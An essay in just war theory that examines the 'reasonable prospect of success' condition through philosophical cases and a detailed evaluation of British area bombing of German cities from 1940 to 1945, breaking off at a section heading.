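Just war theorists mostly take success to mean averting or at least reducing the threat at hand. McInerney, in *Reconceiving the Reasonable Probability of Success Criterion*, thinks this is too narrow, and his main example is Belgium in 1914. On 2 August Germany demanded free passage for its army. The Belgian chief of staff told the Crown Council that his troops could not halt an attack because they were being reorganised and had no heavy guns. The government refused anyway. By McInerney's account, its resistance delayed the Germans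 by two days, there were 5,000 civilian casualties in August alone, and Germany held Belgium until the end of the war. Yet most writers who discuss the case think the Belgians had a right to fight.

McInerney explains this by widening the definition of success. A state that is bound to lose may still protect other people by destroying so much of the aggressor's equipment that the aggressor cannot attack anyone else. It may also show other governments that conquest brings heavy losses, and strengthen the expectation that states will respect borders. He points to the Falklands War of 1982, which Argentina began after Britain had failed to show that it would fight. Argentina's president, Leopoldo Galtieri, later said he had judged a British military response "scarcely possible".

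A claim of deterrence is hard to disprove, because when deterrence works, nothing happens. McInerney admits that nobody can verify whether Belgium deterred anyone, and that Germany invaded the country again 26 years later. He replies that the condition depends only on what the Belgian leaders could reasonably have believed, and he quotes one of them, Paul Hymans, who told the council that giving in would betray Belgium's duty to Europe. The quotation is better evidence that Hymans felt an obligation than that he had estimated the effect on future aggressors and found it large enough to justify the deaths.

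The war in Ukraine has prompted even broader definitions of success. An essay in Public Discourse (2023) argues that Ukraine had already succeeded because it had survived. Neilsen (2023), in *Revising, or Rejecting, ‘Reasonable Prospect of Success’ in Just Wars?*, suggests counting a weakened Russia, stronger alliances, a stalemate or a ceasefire as success. She also warns that "success" could become a catch-all term that people apply with hindsight to whatever happened.

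A judge can accept these lesser kinds of success as long as he adjusts the value of the result as well as its probability, since an easier result is usually worth less. Belgium had a good chance of delaying the German army and almost no chance of stopping it, but a short delay justifies far less harm than saving the country would. It would be a mistake to combine the probability of delaying the army with the value of saving the country.

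### How good the chance must be

The word "reasonable" does not specify a probability. Lang (2024), in *Against the Odds*, takes it to mean "not very low". If that describes a fixed minimum, a measure with a lower chance of success fails the test however much is at stake. Alternatively, the judge can multiply the harm a measure could avert by its chance of averting it, and compare the result with the harm the measure would do.

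Hurka takes the second view in *Proportionality and Necessity*, arguing that a separate condition about success adds nothing. On his account, the proportionality condition already forbids a war with little chance of achieving anything, because the war's destruction is out of proportion to its expected benefits.

Pruss (2022), in *The probability of success condition for a just war*, supports this with two invented cases. In the first, Kneebonia fires its only weapon, a missile, at an Elbonian cathedral that took centuries to build. Elbonia can send its only soldier to redirect the missile into the sea. She has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding, and if she fails, the now unarmed Kneebonians will capture her alive. In the second case, part of the Elbonian army is committing genocide, and Kneebonia can stop it only with a faulty missile. The missile has a 1 per cent chance of hitting the right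 headquarters and will otherwise fall harmlessly into the sea. Pruss thinks both acts are justified because failure would do almost no harm. He would keep the condition only as a rule of thumb, since in ordinary wars a poor chance of success usually comes with high expected harm.

These cases refute a fixed minimum, but they depend on knowing exactly how much harm failure would do. A commenter on Pruss's post changed the first case so that nobody knows how the Kneebonians will react to the captured soldier. The foreseeable harm is still small, but the Elbonians would be taking a risk they cannot measure for a very small chance of success. Real governments are nearly always in this position.

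Assessing the chance of success separately is also useful in practice, because a single combined figure can hide how unreliable a measure is. Uniacke's case for keeping necessity apart from proportionality therefore applies here too. Suppose one plan has a 50 per cent chance of saving 20,000 people and another has a 0.1 per cent chance of saving 10 million. Each saves 10,000 people on average, so a minister who saw only that figure could not tell the plans apart. But the second plan's expected benefit is far more sensitive to error. If its true chance of success is 0.01 per cent, which no adviser could easily distinguish from 0.1 per cent, the expected benefit falls to 1,000 people.

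Hurka and Pruss seem right about what makes an unpromising measure wrong, and Uniacke seems right about how to investigate one. The judge should first estimate the chance that the measure will work and state it openly, then weigh it against the stakes. If the chance is very low, the whole case for the measure may rest on a guess.

### The doomed victim

In 2008 Daniel Statman described a puzzle about the condition, which Hereth (2022) quotes at length in *Honorable Survivors*. In April 1943 Jews in the Warsaw ghetto took up arms against the Germans who were deporting them to the death camp at Treblinka. The fighters knew they would almost certainly die, and one of their leaders said they were fighting for "three lines in history". If killing in self-defence is justified only when it is likely to save someone, they seem to have had no right to kill the Germans. Helen Frowe raises the same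 problem with the case of a woman who cannot stop a man from raping her but can break his wrist, which hardly anyone thinks it would be wrong for her to do.

Statman answers that whether resistance can succeed depends on what the victims are defending. An aggressor threatens their honour as well as their lives, because he treats them as objects to use. By resisting, they show him, themselves and anyone watching that they are more than that. On this view, resistance almost always meets the success condition, because even a hopeless fight protects the victims' honour.

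Bowen (2016), in *Necessity and Liability*, doubts that the victims are defending their honour. Once an attack has begun, the attacker has already treated the victim as an object, so her resistance can only restore her honour. But if she may hurt him to restore it, she could presumably also do so the next day, when she finds him drinking in a bar, and that looks like revenge. Bowen also thinks that honour can justify only limited harm. Someone who can safely retreat from a murderer may perhaps break the murderer's leg to assert himself, but may not kill him. This is a serious difficulty for Statman, whose main example involves killing. Finally, Bowen objects that if the purpose is to send a message, words or peaceful defiance might be enough. He cites Gandhi's followers, who did not fight back when soldiers beat them during the Salt March.

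Hereth turns the last point into a dilemma. Victims who do not resist either lose their honour or keep it. The first option implies that people who submitted to rape or deportation ought to feel ashamed, which is repugnant. But if victims keep their honour without fighting, then those who fight do not need violence to protect it, and the harm they do is unnecessary.

A better answer is based on the attacker's culpability. Øverland (2011), in *On Disproportionate Force and Fighting in Vain*, argues that a culpable aggressor has a reduced claim to protection, so his victims may sometimes fight him with little or no hope of winning. This fits the view that weighs the chance against the stakes. If harm to the aggressor counts for very little, a very small chance of saving an innocent life is enough to justify it. Øverland's argument also explains why the Warsaw fighters could kill, which honour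 alone may not. But weighing the chance against the stakes does not justify force when the chance is exactly zero, as it is for Frowe's victim. She needs another justification, perhaps that the attacker deserves to be hurt, or that hurting him will deter others or spare her some later suffering. Readers who find none of these convincing, and still think she may break his wrist, will have to accept that defending oneself is not the only reason for using force on an attacker.

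### States that fight against the odds

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Neilsen writes, experts forecast that Kyiv would fall within the week. On those forecasts, Ukraine's resistance was not likely enough to succeed, so Ukraine should not have fought. This is troubling, Lang writes, because the more powerful an aggressor is, the less right anyone has to resist, which gives aggressors a reason to become too strong to oppose.

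Lang still thinks the condition makes sense for states, because a government decides for other people. A president who orders an army to fight a stronger one is mostly risking the lives of others, unlike a woman who fights a stronger attacker herself. Soldiers fight under orders, and their commanders should not waste their lives. Civilians die as well, and an unscrupulous invader may attack them deliberately if their army resists. Uniacke (2014), in *Self-Defence, Just War, and a Reasonable Prospect of Success*, likewise argues that war requires a reasonable prospect of success but personal self-defence does not, and attributes the difference to political authority and the responsibility that comes with it.

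Neilsen replies that the civilians of an invaded country are more than bystanders. The army is fighting for them, they stand to gain from its resistance, and in Ukraine many of them volunteered. She suggests that they have a right to fight despite the odds if they want to. Lang partly agrees that popular support may help to justify resistance if people have been told the truth about their chances. Consent makes a difference only for those who give it, so it does not cover small children or people in a third country who would suffer from the war.

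Neilsen also argues that nobody can know the odds at the start of a war. Early forecasts for Ukraine failed to account for its morale, its leadership and the weapons its allies would send, while Vladimir Putin greatly overrated his own army. She therefore considers applying the condition only to conduct within war, not to the decision to go to war. It would then forbid attacks like the one at the Nek in Gallipoli, where commanders sent wave after wave of Australian troops to be shot down. But a leader who may not order one hopeless attack surely may not start a war that would consist of such attacks. The failed forecasts are a reason to use a wide range of estimates and to include allies and morale, but they do not show that Ukraine's leaders should have ignored the odds.

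### Whether extremity lowers the bar

People who defend desperate measures often say that a small chance of success is enough when the alternative is ruin. Neilsen reports that traditional just war theorists, for example, presume that some armed response is permissible when a community's survival is at stake, even if its chances of success are small. She objects that there is little point in having a prospect-of-success condition if people can set it aside so easily in an emergency.

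Her objection works against a fixed minimum. But if the judge weighs the chance against the stakes, an emergency changes what the condition requires rather than setting it aside. Let *D* be the harm the disaster would do, *H* the morally weighted harm the measure would do, and *d* the difference *p* − *q* between the chances of averting the disaster with and without the measure. The measure does more good than harm only if *d* × *D* is greater than *H*, so *d* must be greater than *H* / *D*. The claim is therefore true to the extent that, if the disaster is twice as bad and the measure does the same harm, half the improvement in the chance of averting it is enough.

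Three things limit it. First, desperate measures tend to do more harm than ordinary ones, and if *H* grows as fast as *D*, the required improvement stays the same.

The test should also account for the risk that the measure will make things worse. When a measure has only a tiny chance of averting a disaster, even a tiny chance of causing it matters. People who justify such a measure by the size of the disaster seldom subtract the chance of causing it from the chance of averting it. A measure with a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a country's ruin and a 2 in 1,000 chance of causing it is worse than doing nothing, and the worse the ruin would be, the stronger the case against the measure.

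The third limit concerns whom the attempt harms. Lang thinks leaders should not make decisions that will predictably end in mass slaughter, unless they suspect that their people face enslavement or mass killing in any case. People whom the enemy will kill anyway lose little by fighting, so for them *H* is small. "We have nothing to lose" is most nearly true in this situation, but only of the people in danger, because anyone else the measure harms loses everything they had.

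### Harming innocent third parties against the odds

Someone who accepts the doomed victim's right to resist might extend it to measures that harm uninvolved people. The best argument for doing so starts from the innocence of those in danger. Suppose a leader may kill one uninvolved person if this is certain to save 1,000 others, the higher of the two figures Hurka mentions. A 10 per cent chance of saving 10,000 people also saves 1,000 on average. If the leader may act only in the first case, the 10,000 seem to lose their claim to help merely because they are harder to help. Taking the average already discounts their lives for the uncertainty, and it is not obvious why the leader should discount them again.

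The argument against harming third parties in a defence that is likely to fail is that none of the reasons for letting victims resist applies to them. An uninvolved person has not reduced his claim to protection by attacking anyone. Like the civilians in Walzer's wager, he has no say in the attempt and gains nothing from it. Victims also do not defend their honour by treating someone else as an object to use. Frowe, whom Neilsen quotes, holds that a person may not defend himself with force that is likely to be futile if it would expose bystanders to significant harm. Øverland thinks success matters more in war than in private self-defence because wars normally kill people who are innocent or not very culpable.

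Øverland also cites an example from Judith Jarvis Thomson. A villain is shooting at you, and your only escape is across a bridge that can hold only one person. Someone is already on it, and if you run across, he will fall to his death. It is hard to believe that running would be permissible even if it were certain to save you. If you would probably be shot even if you ran, running would probably lead to two deaths instead of one.

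The second argument is stronger, at least on whether the permission extends beyond the aggressor. The victim's right to fight an aggressor even when she is unlikely to succeed depends on facts about the aggressor, so it gives her no right against anyone else. The first argument supports a different permission, to harm the innocent as the lesser evil, which is subject to the heavy weights that Hurka describes. Given those weights, a poor chance of success will usually be too low to justify the harm.

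### An example with invented numbers

Suppose an enemy column is about to enter a town and kill all 10,000 inhabitants. The defenders have time for only one measure, which would raise the chance of preventing the massacre from zero to 5 per cent, and no milder option has any chance of preventing it. An inhabitant's death counts as 1 unit of harm, an attacking soldier's death as 0.1, and the death of an uninvolved person whom the defenders deliberately endanger as 100, the lower of Hurka's two figures. Hurka's figure is only a rough guide, and the other numbers are invented. A 5 per cent chance of saving 10,000 people averts an expected 500 units of harm.

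In one version, the defenders ambush the column and kill 200 of its soldiers. In the other, they force 40 people from a neutral village to stand across the road as a human barrier. Each villager has an even chance of dying, so the expected number of deaths is 20.

| Measure | Expected harm inflicted | Expected harm averted | Chance at which it breaks even | Verdict at 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
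| Ambush | 20 | 500 | 0.2 per cent | Passes |
| Human barrier | 2,000 | 500 | 20 per cent | Fails |

The two measures are equally likely to work, so any fixed minimum chance of success would either forbid both, as 10 per cent would, or allow both, as 1 per cent would.

Whether the barrier passes depends on the weight given to each villager's death. It would pass if that weight were less than 25, and pass easily if all lives counted equally. The result also depends on the size of the disaster. If the town had 100,000 inhabitants, a 5 per cent chance would avert 5,000 units, and the barrier would pass at a weight of 100, though not at Hurka's higher figure of 1,000. People who think it is always wrong to use the innocent in this way will see this as a fault in the method. A leader could also get a measure to pass by exaggerating the disaster, which should concern even those who accept the method.

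To apply the test to a real proposal:

1. Name the result that would justify the harm, and say what it is worth.

2. Estimate the chance of that result with the measure and without it. The difference is the improvement to weigh.

3. Divide the weighted harm of the measure by the harm that the disaster would do. The improvement must be greater than this.

4. Vary the estimates, as in the test of necessity, and reject a measure that would harm innocent people if it passes only on the most hopeful ones.

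### How people inflate the odds

Supporters of the human barrier would have to exaggerate its chances about fourfold to get it approved. They could do this without lying by counting an intermediate result as success. Suppose the barrier has an 80 per cent chance of stopping the column. If the column stops, a relief force has a 25 per cent chance of arriving in time, and if it arrives, a 25 per cent chance of winning. An officer whose job is to stop the column will naturally and correctly report 80 per cent, but the villagers are risking their lives to save the town, and the chance of that is only 5 per cent. Similarly, a bomber crew can destroy its target without bringing victory any closer.

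Planners also tend to forget that the opponent will respond. The 80 per cent estimate assumes that the enemy commander will halt when he sees villagers on the road. If the chance of stopping him is really 40 per cent, because he may drive through them or find another route, the chance of saving the town falls to 2.5 per cent. Lang describes a mugger who has threatened to kill anyone who resists, so a victim who merely shoves him must expect a far more violent reply. A victim who ignored that threat would misjudge both his chance of keeping his wallet and the harm he was risking.

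McInerney uses the game of Chicken to show that a display of resolve can deter an enemy. Two drivers speed towards each other, and the one who swerves loses. A driver who convinces the other that he will not swerve can expect to win. But the other driver can reason in the same way, and if both commit themselves, they crash. An estimate based on only one driver committing himself will therefore be far too hopeful. A government can reduce this error by asking people who did not design the measure to plan the enemy's reply, and by estimating the odds and the harm only after seeing their plan.

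## British city bombing, 1940 to 1945: what leaders knew at each decision

By Walzer's figures, Britain's bombing of German cities killed about 300,000 people, most of them civilians, and seriously injured another 780,000. Ministers and air marshals relaxed the bombing rules in a series of decisions between 1940 and 1942, then continued the policy until 1945 as the war changed. Anyone judging these decisions has to test each one on the evidence available at the time, leaving aside what the raids later achieved.

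### Late 1940: the order to aim at city centres

In June 1940 the Air Ministry still required bomber crews to identify and aim at a particular target, and forbade indiscriminate bombing. In November, after the German raid on Coventry, the ministry told Bomber Command, the RAF's long-range bombing force, to aim at the centre of a city. Bomber Command carried out the first area attack that December, on Mannheim.

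Churchill had reached the idea by 8 July 1940, when he wrote to Lord Beaverbrook, the minister of aircraft production. France had just fallen, the United States was neutral, and Britain had no ally on the Continent that could beat the German army. In the letter, quoted in *Churchill and Bombing Policy* (Gilbert, 2005), Churchill saw "only one sure path" to victory, an "absolutely devastating, exterminating attack" on Germany by heavy bombers. In September he told his advisers that the fighters were Britain's salvation but that "the bombers alone provide the means of victory".

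That sentence contains two aims, survival and victory, and the necessity condition gives a different answer for each.

Britain could have lost the war quickly in two ways, by invasion or by starvation. It needed fighters to resist an invasion, and bombers to sink the barges that Germany was collecting in the Channel ports. Churchill told his air minister, Sir Archibald Sinclair, on 3 July 1940 that the barges were the urgent target. Britain also had to protect its shipping to avoid starvation, and in March 1941 Churchill ordered Bomber Command to concentrate for four months on German submarines and the aircraft that hunted British ships. Attacking these targets was less harmful than bombing cities and more useful against both dangers. City bombing was therefore unnecessary for survival, at least in the short run.

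Whether city bombing was necessary for victory is harder to judge. After Dunkirk, Britain no longer had an army fighting in France for the bombers to support. The main alternative was to wait, keep up the naval blockade, attack military targets and hope for allies. Walzer notes that the rules of war would have required this and that there was considerable military pressure for it. But in November 1940 nobody in London could count on allies. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, was in Berlin, where his German counterpart was telling him that the British Empire was finished. Walzer's wager was most plausibly necessary at this point, because a leader could reasonably have judged that waiting meant leaving Hitler in control of Europe for good.

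Bellamy denies that bombing cities was necessary even then. He argues that Britain had the Commonwealth behind it, that the Luftwaffe's failure to win control of the air averted the emergency, and that bombing cities would have done nothing to stop an invading army. He also argues that the choice looked so stark only because the RAF had spent twenty years preparing to attack the enemy's population. In lectures between 1931 and 1934, the RAF officer John Slessor had proposed using aircraft against an army's supply lines, headquarters and transport instead.

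The points about invasion are sound. The point about Slessor is weaker as an argument about necessity in 1940, because ministers had to choose among the options they then had, and his plan was meant to help an expeditionary force that Germany had just driven out of France. Whether leaders may plead necessity when their own earlier choices created it is a separate question.

Bellamy could have made a stronger objection by asking what the raids of that winter were supposed to accomplish. Gilbert reports that in the summer of 1940 the whole British bomber force could drop 65 to 70 tons of bombs a night for a week. *Are We Beasts?* (Harmon 1991) reports that German raids on London killed 14,000 people and seriously wounded 20,000 in two months, yet Britain did not surrender. German crews flew from just across the Channel, while British crews had to fly about ten times as far to reach even the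 cities of western Germany. No reasonable adviser could have expected Britain's smaller, longer-range campaign to force Germany to surrender after the heavier German raids had failed to do so in Britain.

Bombing could bring victory only with a far larger force, which would take years to build. Killing civilians in 1940 did not help build it. Britain could have ordered the heavy bombers, trained the crews on military targets and waited to decide whether to bomb cities until it had a force that might succeed. This would have kept Churchill's one path to victory open and killed far fewer innocent people. Some would still have died, because the crews were so inaccurate that many bombs meant for factories would have hit houses.

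Defenders of the early raids can argue that the raids served other purposes. Harmon writes that Churchill hoped to impress the Germans, the British public and the neutral countries, which might make terms with Hitler if Britain seemed unable to hurt him. Impressing the neutral countries mattered, since Britain's hope of allies depended on looking like a country that would go on fighting, but raids on German docks and factories would also have shown that. As for the British public, Walzer cites a 1941 opinion poll in which about three-quarters of people in some barely bombed rural areas wanted reprisal raids, compared with 45 per cent in heavily bombed central London.

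On the evidence of late 1940, the order to aim at city centres fails the prospect-of-success test because the force that carried it out was too small to win the war. The decision to build a large bomber force passes more easily because it kept a desperate option available.

### 1941 to spring 1942: the accuracy figures and the Cherwell minute

For a few months in early 1941 the Air Staff planned instead to destroy Germany's synthetic oil plants, which it preferred as targets. The planners assumed that half the bombers would find their targets and that bombs would fall within 300 yards of the aiming point. They had reason to doubt both figures. In October 1940 the commander of Bomber Command had estimated that between one in five and one in three aircraft found their main target. Photographs taken on 24 December showed no major damage to two oil plants at Gelsenkirchen, although nearly 300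 aircraft had reported attacking them.

Churchill too was sceptical of "cut and dried calculations" that showed how bombing would win the war. He told the Defence Committee so, and recalled that similar calculations about the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, had proved wrong. Gilbert dates the remark to January 1942, but it seems to come from the discussion of the oil plan a year earlier.

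By April 1941 the Air Staff thought that the usual aiming error was nearer 1,000 yards. Sir Charles Portal, the chief of the Air Staff, gave up on oil targets. He told Sinclair in July that the best economic target "is not worth pursuing if it is not tactically attainable". That was a sensible but incomplete test. It led the Air Staff to look for targets large enough to hit, which meant cities, but the ability to hit cities was no evidence that doing so would win the war.

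In August 1941 David Butt, a civil servant working for Churchill's scientific adviser, finished a study of more than 600 photographs taken from bombers during night raids that summer. He counted how many of the aircraft recorded as attacking their target had come within five miles of it.

| Raids | Attacking aircraft within five miles of the target |
|---|---|
| All targets | 1 in 3 |
| French ports | 2 in 3 |
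| Germany | 1 in 4 |
| The Ruhr | 1 in 10 |
| Full moon | 2 in 5 |
| New moon | 1 in 15 |

Some crews never attacked. Only about one in five of all the aircraft that took off came within five miles of the target, which, as Harmon points out, means anywhere in an area of 75 square miles.

These figures damaged the case for precise bombing at night. The government concluded that crews should aim at what they could hit, though it could instead have concluded that Bomber Command should do less over Germany until it could navigate, and help the navy in the meantime. On 14 February 1942 a new directive made the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers, the main target of the bombing. The instructions specified built-up areas as the aiming points, rather than targets such as dockyards or aircraft factories. Arthur Harris, who believed in the policy, took over Bomber Command the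 same month.

The best-known argument for it is a one-page minute that Lord Cherwell, the physicist Frederick Lindemann, sent to Churchill six weeks later, on 30 March. Cherwell was Churchill's scientific adviser. Time.Graphics' *The Cherwell Memorandum* reproduces the opening of the minute, which uses a figure from German raids on British towns that one ton of bombs on a built-up area makes 100 to 200 people homeless. Cherwell reckoned that each new bomber would fly about 14 sorties before it was lost and drop about 3 tons on each. That gave a lifetime total of about 40 tons, enough to make 4,000 to 8,000 people homeless. He expected about 10,000 bombers by the middle of 1943, and calculated that if half their bombs fell on the built-up areas of the 58 largest German towns, most of the 22 million inhabitants would lose their homes. He had "little doubt that this would break the spirit of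 the people".

Two scientists immediately challenged the arithmetic. Sir Henry Tizard had led the government's pre-war work on radar defence, and Patrick Blackett ran operational research for the navy. According to the novelist and scientific civil servant C. P. Snow, Tizard thought the estimate of houses destroyed was five times too high, and Blackett, working separately, thought it was six times too high. Tizard argued that the force Britain would actually have could not produce a decisive result by the middle of 1943, though he did not reject bombing as such. Walzer suspects that the scientists who attacked the minute also had moral objections, but knows of no occasion when they stated any.

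A reader of the minute could also have checked it against a raid that had just taken place. On the night of 28 March, Bomber Command attacked Lübeck, an old Baltic port. The Government of Canada's history of its wartime air force describes clear skies, a nearly full moon and a coastline that made navigation easy. The aircraft carried 303 tons of bombs. The raid killed 312 people and made 15,000 homeless, or about 50 for each ton carried. Cherwell's assumptions imply between 50 and 100 per ton, allowing for the half of the bombs he expected to miss. So in nearly ideal conditions, the crews had only just reached the low end of the average he expected across all targets and weather.

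Even if he was right about the houses, the plan could work only if homelessness broke the Germans' spirit and this in turn ended the war.

Opinions differed on whether bombing would break German morale. In December 1940 the Ministry of Information had reported that the Germans would not stand a quarter of the bombing that the British had taken. This was a guess about national character, and the bombing of Britain's own cities, the one large test that British leaders had seen for themselves, suggested the opposite. Churchill had seen similar evidence in the First World War. As minister of munitions in 1917, he wrote that terrorising civilians from the air was unlikely to compel a surrender, since German raids had roused the British rather than cowed them. The papers contained very little on how broken morale would end the war. Demoralised workers in a police state may stay at home or work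 badly, but it is hard to say how they would make Hitler stop fighting.

A generous reader might have given each of the three steps an even chance, which would put the chance of bombing alone defeating Germany at one in eight. But Tizard and Blackett gave reasons to think the first step was less likely than that, and London's experience was a reason to think the same of the second. A more sober reader would therefore have put the overall chance well under one in ten.

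Any figure for the harm of a Nazi triumph is bound to be invented, but a rough calculation shows what a defender of the plan has to believe to justify it. At Lübeck, about one person died for every 48 who lost their homes. At that rate, making 22 million people homeless would kill about 460,000. If each of those deaths counts as 100, the lower of the weights that Hurka mentions, the total is 46 million. If a Nazi triumph would be as bad as the death of 500 million people, roughly the population of Europe, the bombing would have to improve the chance of preventing it by a little over 9 percentage points. At Hurka's higher weight of 1,000, the required improvement would be 92 points.

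A 12.5 per cent chance clears the lower bar only for a country with no other hope. By the spring of 1942 Britain had two new allies. Germany had invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941 and failed to take Moscow that winter, and the United States had entered the war in December. Suppose the three countries had an even chance of winning without the bombing. Then Germany would have lost anyway in half of the cases where the bombing worked. The bombing therefore improves the chance of winning by only about 6 percentage points, so the plan fails even on the generous estimate.

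Defenders of the bombing could make a more modest claim, that raids would force Germany to keep guns and fighters at home and so help the Soviet army in what might be its last year of resistance. Harmon quotes Churchill warning his staff, even before Harris took over, that bombing was not decisive but was "a formidable method of injuring the enemy". This was far more believable than Cherwell's conclusion. But if bombing could only help an ally's army to win, leaders would have had to show that burning houses helped the Soviet Union more than sending supplies or bombing German airfields and railways did, a comparison that Cherwell's minute did not make.

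### July 1942: "other possibilities open"

Churchill reviewed the war in July 1942, while American commanders were in London to argue about invading the Continent. World War II Today's *Churchill demands 'severe ruthless bombing of Germany'* dates the review to 21 July. He recalled that when Britain was fighting alone and was asked how it would win, it answered that it would shatter Germany by bombing. Since then, he wrote, Soviet resistance and American manpower and munitions had "rendered other possibilities open".

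Walzer calls this the decisive point. The man responsible for the policy said in writing that Britain had another way to win, and in Walzer's view that rules the bombing out. On his argument, even if bombing had been certain to defeat Germany, it would have been unnecessary once the Allied armies had a reasonable chance of doing so.

The argument does not require that the danger had passed, because Walzer's condition requires only a reasonable chance of another way, not certainty. In July 1942 German troops were advancing towards Stalingrad and the oilfields of the Caucasus, and nobody could be sure the Soviet Union would survive the year. A supporter of bombing could say that it was far too soon to give up any weapon, but Walzer would let Britain keep using the bombers against legitimate military targets. Churchill had less excuse than most for claiming ignorance, since he had stated the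 relevant fact himself.

He drew the opposite conclusion, saying it would be a mistake to abandon the original idea, because ruthless bombing on a growing scale would cripple Germany's war effort and make life intolerable for most of its people. He gave reasons to think the bombing was useful, but none to think it was still the only way.

Eight days later the Evening Post, a New Zealand newspaper, printed a message to the German people in Harris's name. According to its report, *Daily Bombings By R.A.F* (1942), the message said that Britain was bombing Germany "city by city" to make it impossible to go on with the war, and that this was the only way. The propaganda still used the argument of 1940, which Churchill had just described as out of date. Airminded's *You have no chance* treats the words as not really Harris's own and quotes the Manchester Guardian, which had doubts about them and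 thought that a similar threat during the German raids on Britain would only have made people demand fiercer efforts from their government.

The best argument for continuing the bombing after July 1942 is that it might help keep the Soviet Union in the war. Harmon shows how much Churchill feared that Stalin would make a separate peace, as the Bolsheviks had in 1918. When Churchill went to Moscow in August, he had to tell Stalin that there would be no invasion of France that year. He offered bombing instead, said that Britain regarded German morale as a military target, and talked of shattering twenty more cities. Stalin reportedly smiled. If the raids did keep the Soviet Union in the war, they protected the Soviet war effort, which was also the alternative that made the raids unnecessary.

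Keeping the Soviet Union in the war would be a real justification for bombing houses if anyone had good evidence that the bombing was necessary. The Soviet Union was fighting for its existence against an enemy that was murdering its people, so it had strong reasons to continue whether or not Britain bombed Cologne. Stalin wanted German forces drawn away from his front, which raids on military targets could also do. Churchill needed grounds for thinking that attacks on houses were needed to keep the Soviet Union fighting, and Stalin's smile at a meeting was weak evidence of that.

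*Area Bombing in World War II*, a 1983 article, suggests why the policy outlived the emergency. It faults Walzer's history and argues that, even if his facts are right, he overlooks what it means for a politician to start an immoral practice that becomes part of common life. By the summer of 1942, Britain had a commander devoted to bombing cities, factories building the aircraft for it, and a public used to hearing about it. A leader who weighs only the first raid leaves out the raids that will follow because of it. The risk that a measure will continue after it stops being necessary should count toward its expected harm from the start.

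### 1943 to 1945: a shorter war

Once the Allies expected to win, the justification for the bombing changed. Harris argued that destroying cities would end the war sooner than anything else and that fewer people would die overall, even counting the civilians killed. He saw nothing immoral in attacking a population because he regarded the war as between nations, not only between armies.

Walzer replies that Harris was by then proposing to kill innocent people to win sooner and with fewer losses, not to prevent a Nazi victory. If that were enough to justify bombing cities, any side that expected to win a just war could do it, and the exception for supreme emergencies would cover ordinary wars. Walzer also rejects justifying the bombing by the number of lives it would save. He calls killing 278,966 civilians (a number he made up) to prevent an unknown but probably larger number of deaths a "fantastic,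 godlike, frightening, and horrendous act".

He reaches this conclusion a little too quickly. Many of the people who would die in a longer war were as innocent as the people of Hamburg, including prisoners in the death camps and civilians in occupied countries, whom the Nazis were killing in enormous numbers. Someone who accepts that harming the innocent can be right as a lesser evil cannot dismiss an earlier peace as mere convenience. If the city raids had been likely to end the war months sooner, and nothing else could have done so, Harris would have had a serious argument, though not one from supreme emergency.

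The argument for bombing cities to shorten the war would still have had to pass the test of necessity, where it was weakest. Navigation improved quickly after 1942, and before the invasion of France in June 1944 Bomber Command gave priority to particular military targets such as railways. Commanders could therefore compare two ways of shortening the war, one of which did not require them to aim at homes. Many people at the time thought that oil or transport was the better target. Harris treated such targets as diversions from his real work, but a commander who wants to kill civilians to save time has to show that attacking other targets would save less of it.

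Harmon is a useful source because he sympathises with Churchill. He thinks area bombing was a "tragic necessity" for much of the war, given how crude the bombers were and how evil the enemy was, but he concludes that the Allies could and should have given it up in the last phase, when they had more precise means and Germany was losing. He also reports that Churchill, watching a film of the raids on the Ruhr in June 1943, suddenly sat up and said, "Are we beasts? Are we taking this too far?" His question does not seem to have led to a review of the policy.

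One result was the British and American air attack on Dresden in February 1945, when Germany was close to defeat. Walzer says about 100,000 people died, a common figure when he wrote, but a commission of historians set up by the city reported in 2010 that the raids had killed at most 25,000. The correction matters, but it does not justify the attack, because the tests depend on what the planners expected to gain and what else they could have done.

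Harmon gives several reasons why Dresden was chosen. It was on Harris's list of large cities. It was also a centre of road and rail traffic behind the southern part of the Eastern Front, and Churchill wanted to help the Soviet advance. Soviet intelligence also reported, wrongly, that one or two German armoured divisions had arrived there from Italy. The planners were entitled to act on this honest mistake, and stopping those divisions would have been a proper military aim. But that aim required attacking railway yards, bridges and troops, not burning down a city of 600,000 people that had few factories and was full of refugees.

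Afterwards Churchill drafted a memorandum telling his chiefs of staff that it was time to review the bombing of cities "simply for the sake of increasing the terror, though under other pretexts". Portal objected that the policy had always been to destroy industry and transport, not to terrorise. His objection is hard to reconcile with the directive of February 1942, which had made civilian morale the main target. Churchill withdrew the draft and signed a milder one, which emphasised that the Allies would soon have to govern the country they were ruining. His request for a review came more than two and a half years after he noted that Britain had other ways to win. By Walzer's reckoning, far more German civilians died in the raids after the emergency had passed than before.

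### What leaders told the public

In July 1941, Churchill described the targets of British bombing as German cities, seaports and "industrial and other military objectives", as the Auckland Star's *Cheering Survey of War Situation* (1941) reported. He and his ministers used similar language throughout the war and did not openly defend city bombing as a crime that an emergency had forced on them. This was partly because they feared that the British and American publics would not support deliberate attacks on civilians. They had some success, as opinion surveys as late as 1944 showed that the great majority of British people still believed the raids were aimed only at military targets.

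Some critics take this as a sign that Walzer attributes to the leaders a justification they did not hold. They argue that if ministers had really thought only bombing cities could save the country, they would have said so, and a frightened public would have agreed.

The objection is weaker than it seems, because a government may have good reasons for a policy and still conceal it. Churchill's letter to Beaverbrook in July 1940 comes close to a private plea of supreme emergency. He described a country with no ally able to beat the German army and saw bombing as the only way through. The tests require that the evidence supported such a belief, whether or not anybody announced it. For the later years, the private record is more damaging to the claim of emergency than the public one, since by July 1942 Churchill was writing that Britain had other ways to win.

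Secrecy did do harm, though, because a government that conceals what it is doing shuts out most of the people who might tell it that the emergency is over. Cherwell's critics were a few scientists with access to his minute, and they argued about bomb tonnages and how many houses would be destroyed. Members of Parliament and voters who believed that the RAF was bombing factories had no reason to ask whether attacks on workers' homes were still necessary.

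## What the bombing achieved, and the case against Walzer's date

Investigators could measure the effects of the raids only once Allied troops had reached the bombed cities. The staff of the United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945) followed the front into Germany, where they inspected several hundred plants and towns, collected government records and questioned nearly all the surviving political and military leaders. They could not visit targets in Soviet-held territory. Britain set up its own inquiry in June 1945. The Zuckerman Archive's *British Bombing Survey Unit* describes the inquiry's main task as assessing what air attack had done to the German war machine, especially to transport, oil and the economy. Harmon writes that both inquiries ranked attacks on land transport among the most effective of the war, and that the British one did not discuss whether the city raids were legitimate.

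### City raids and arms production

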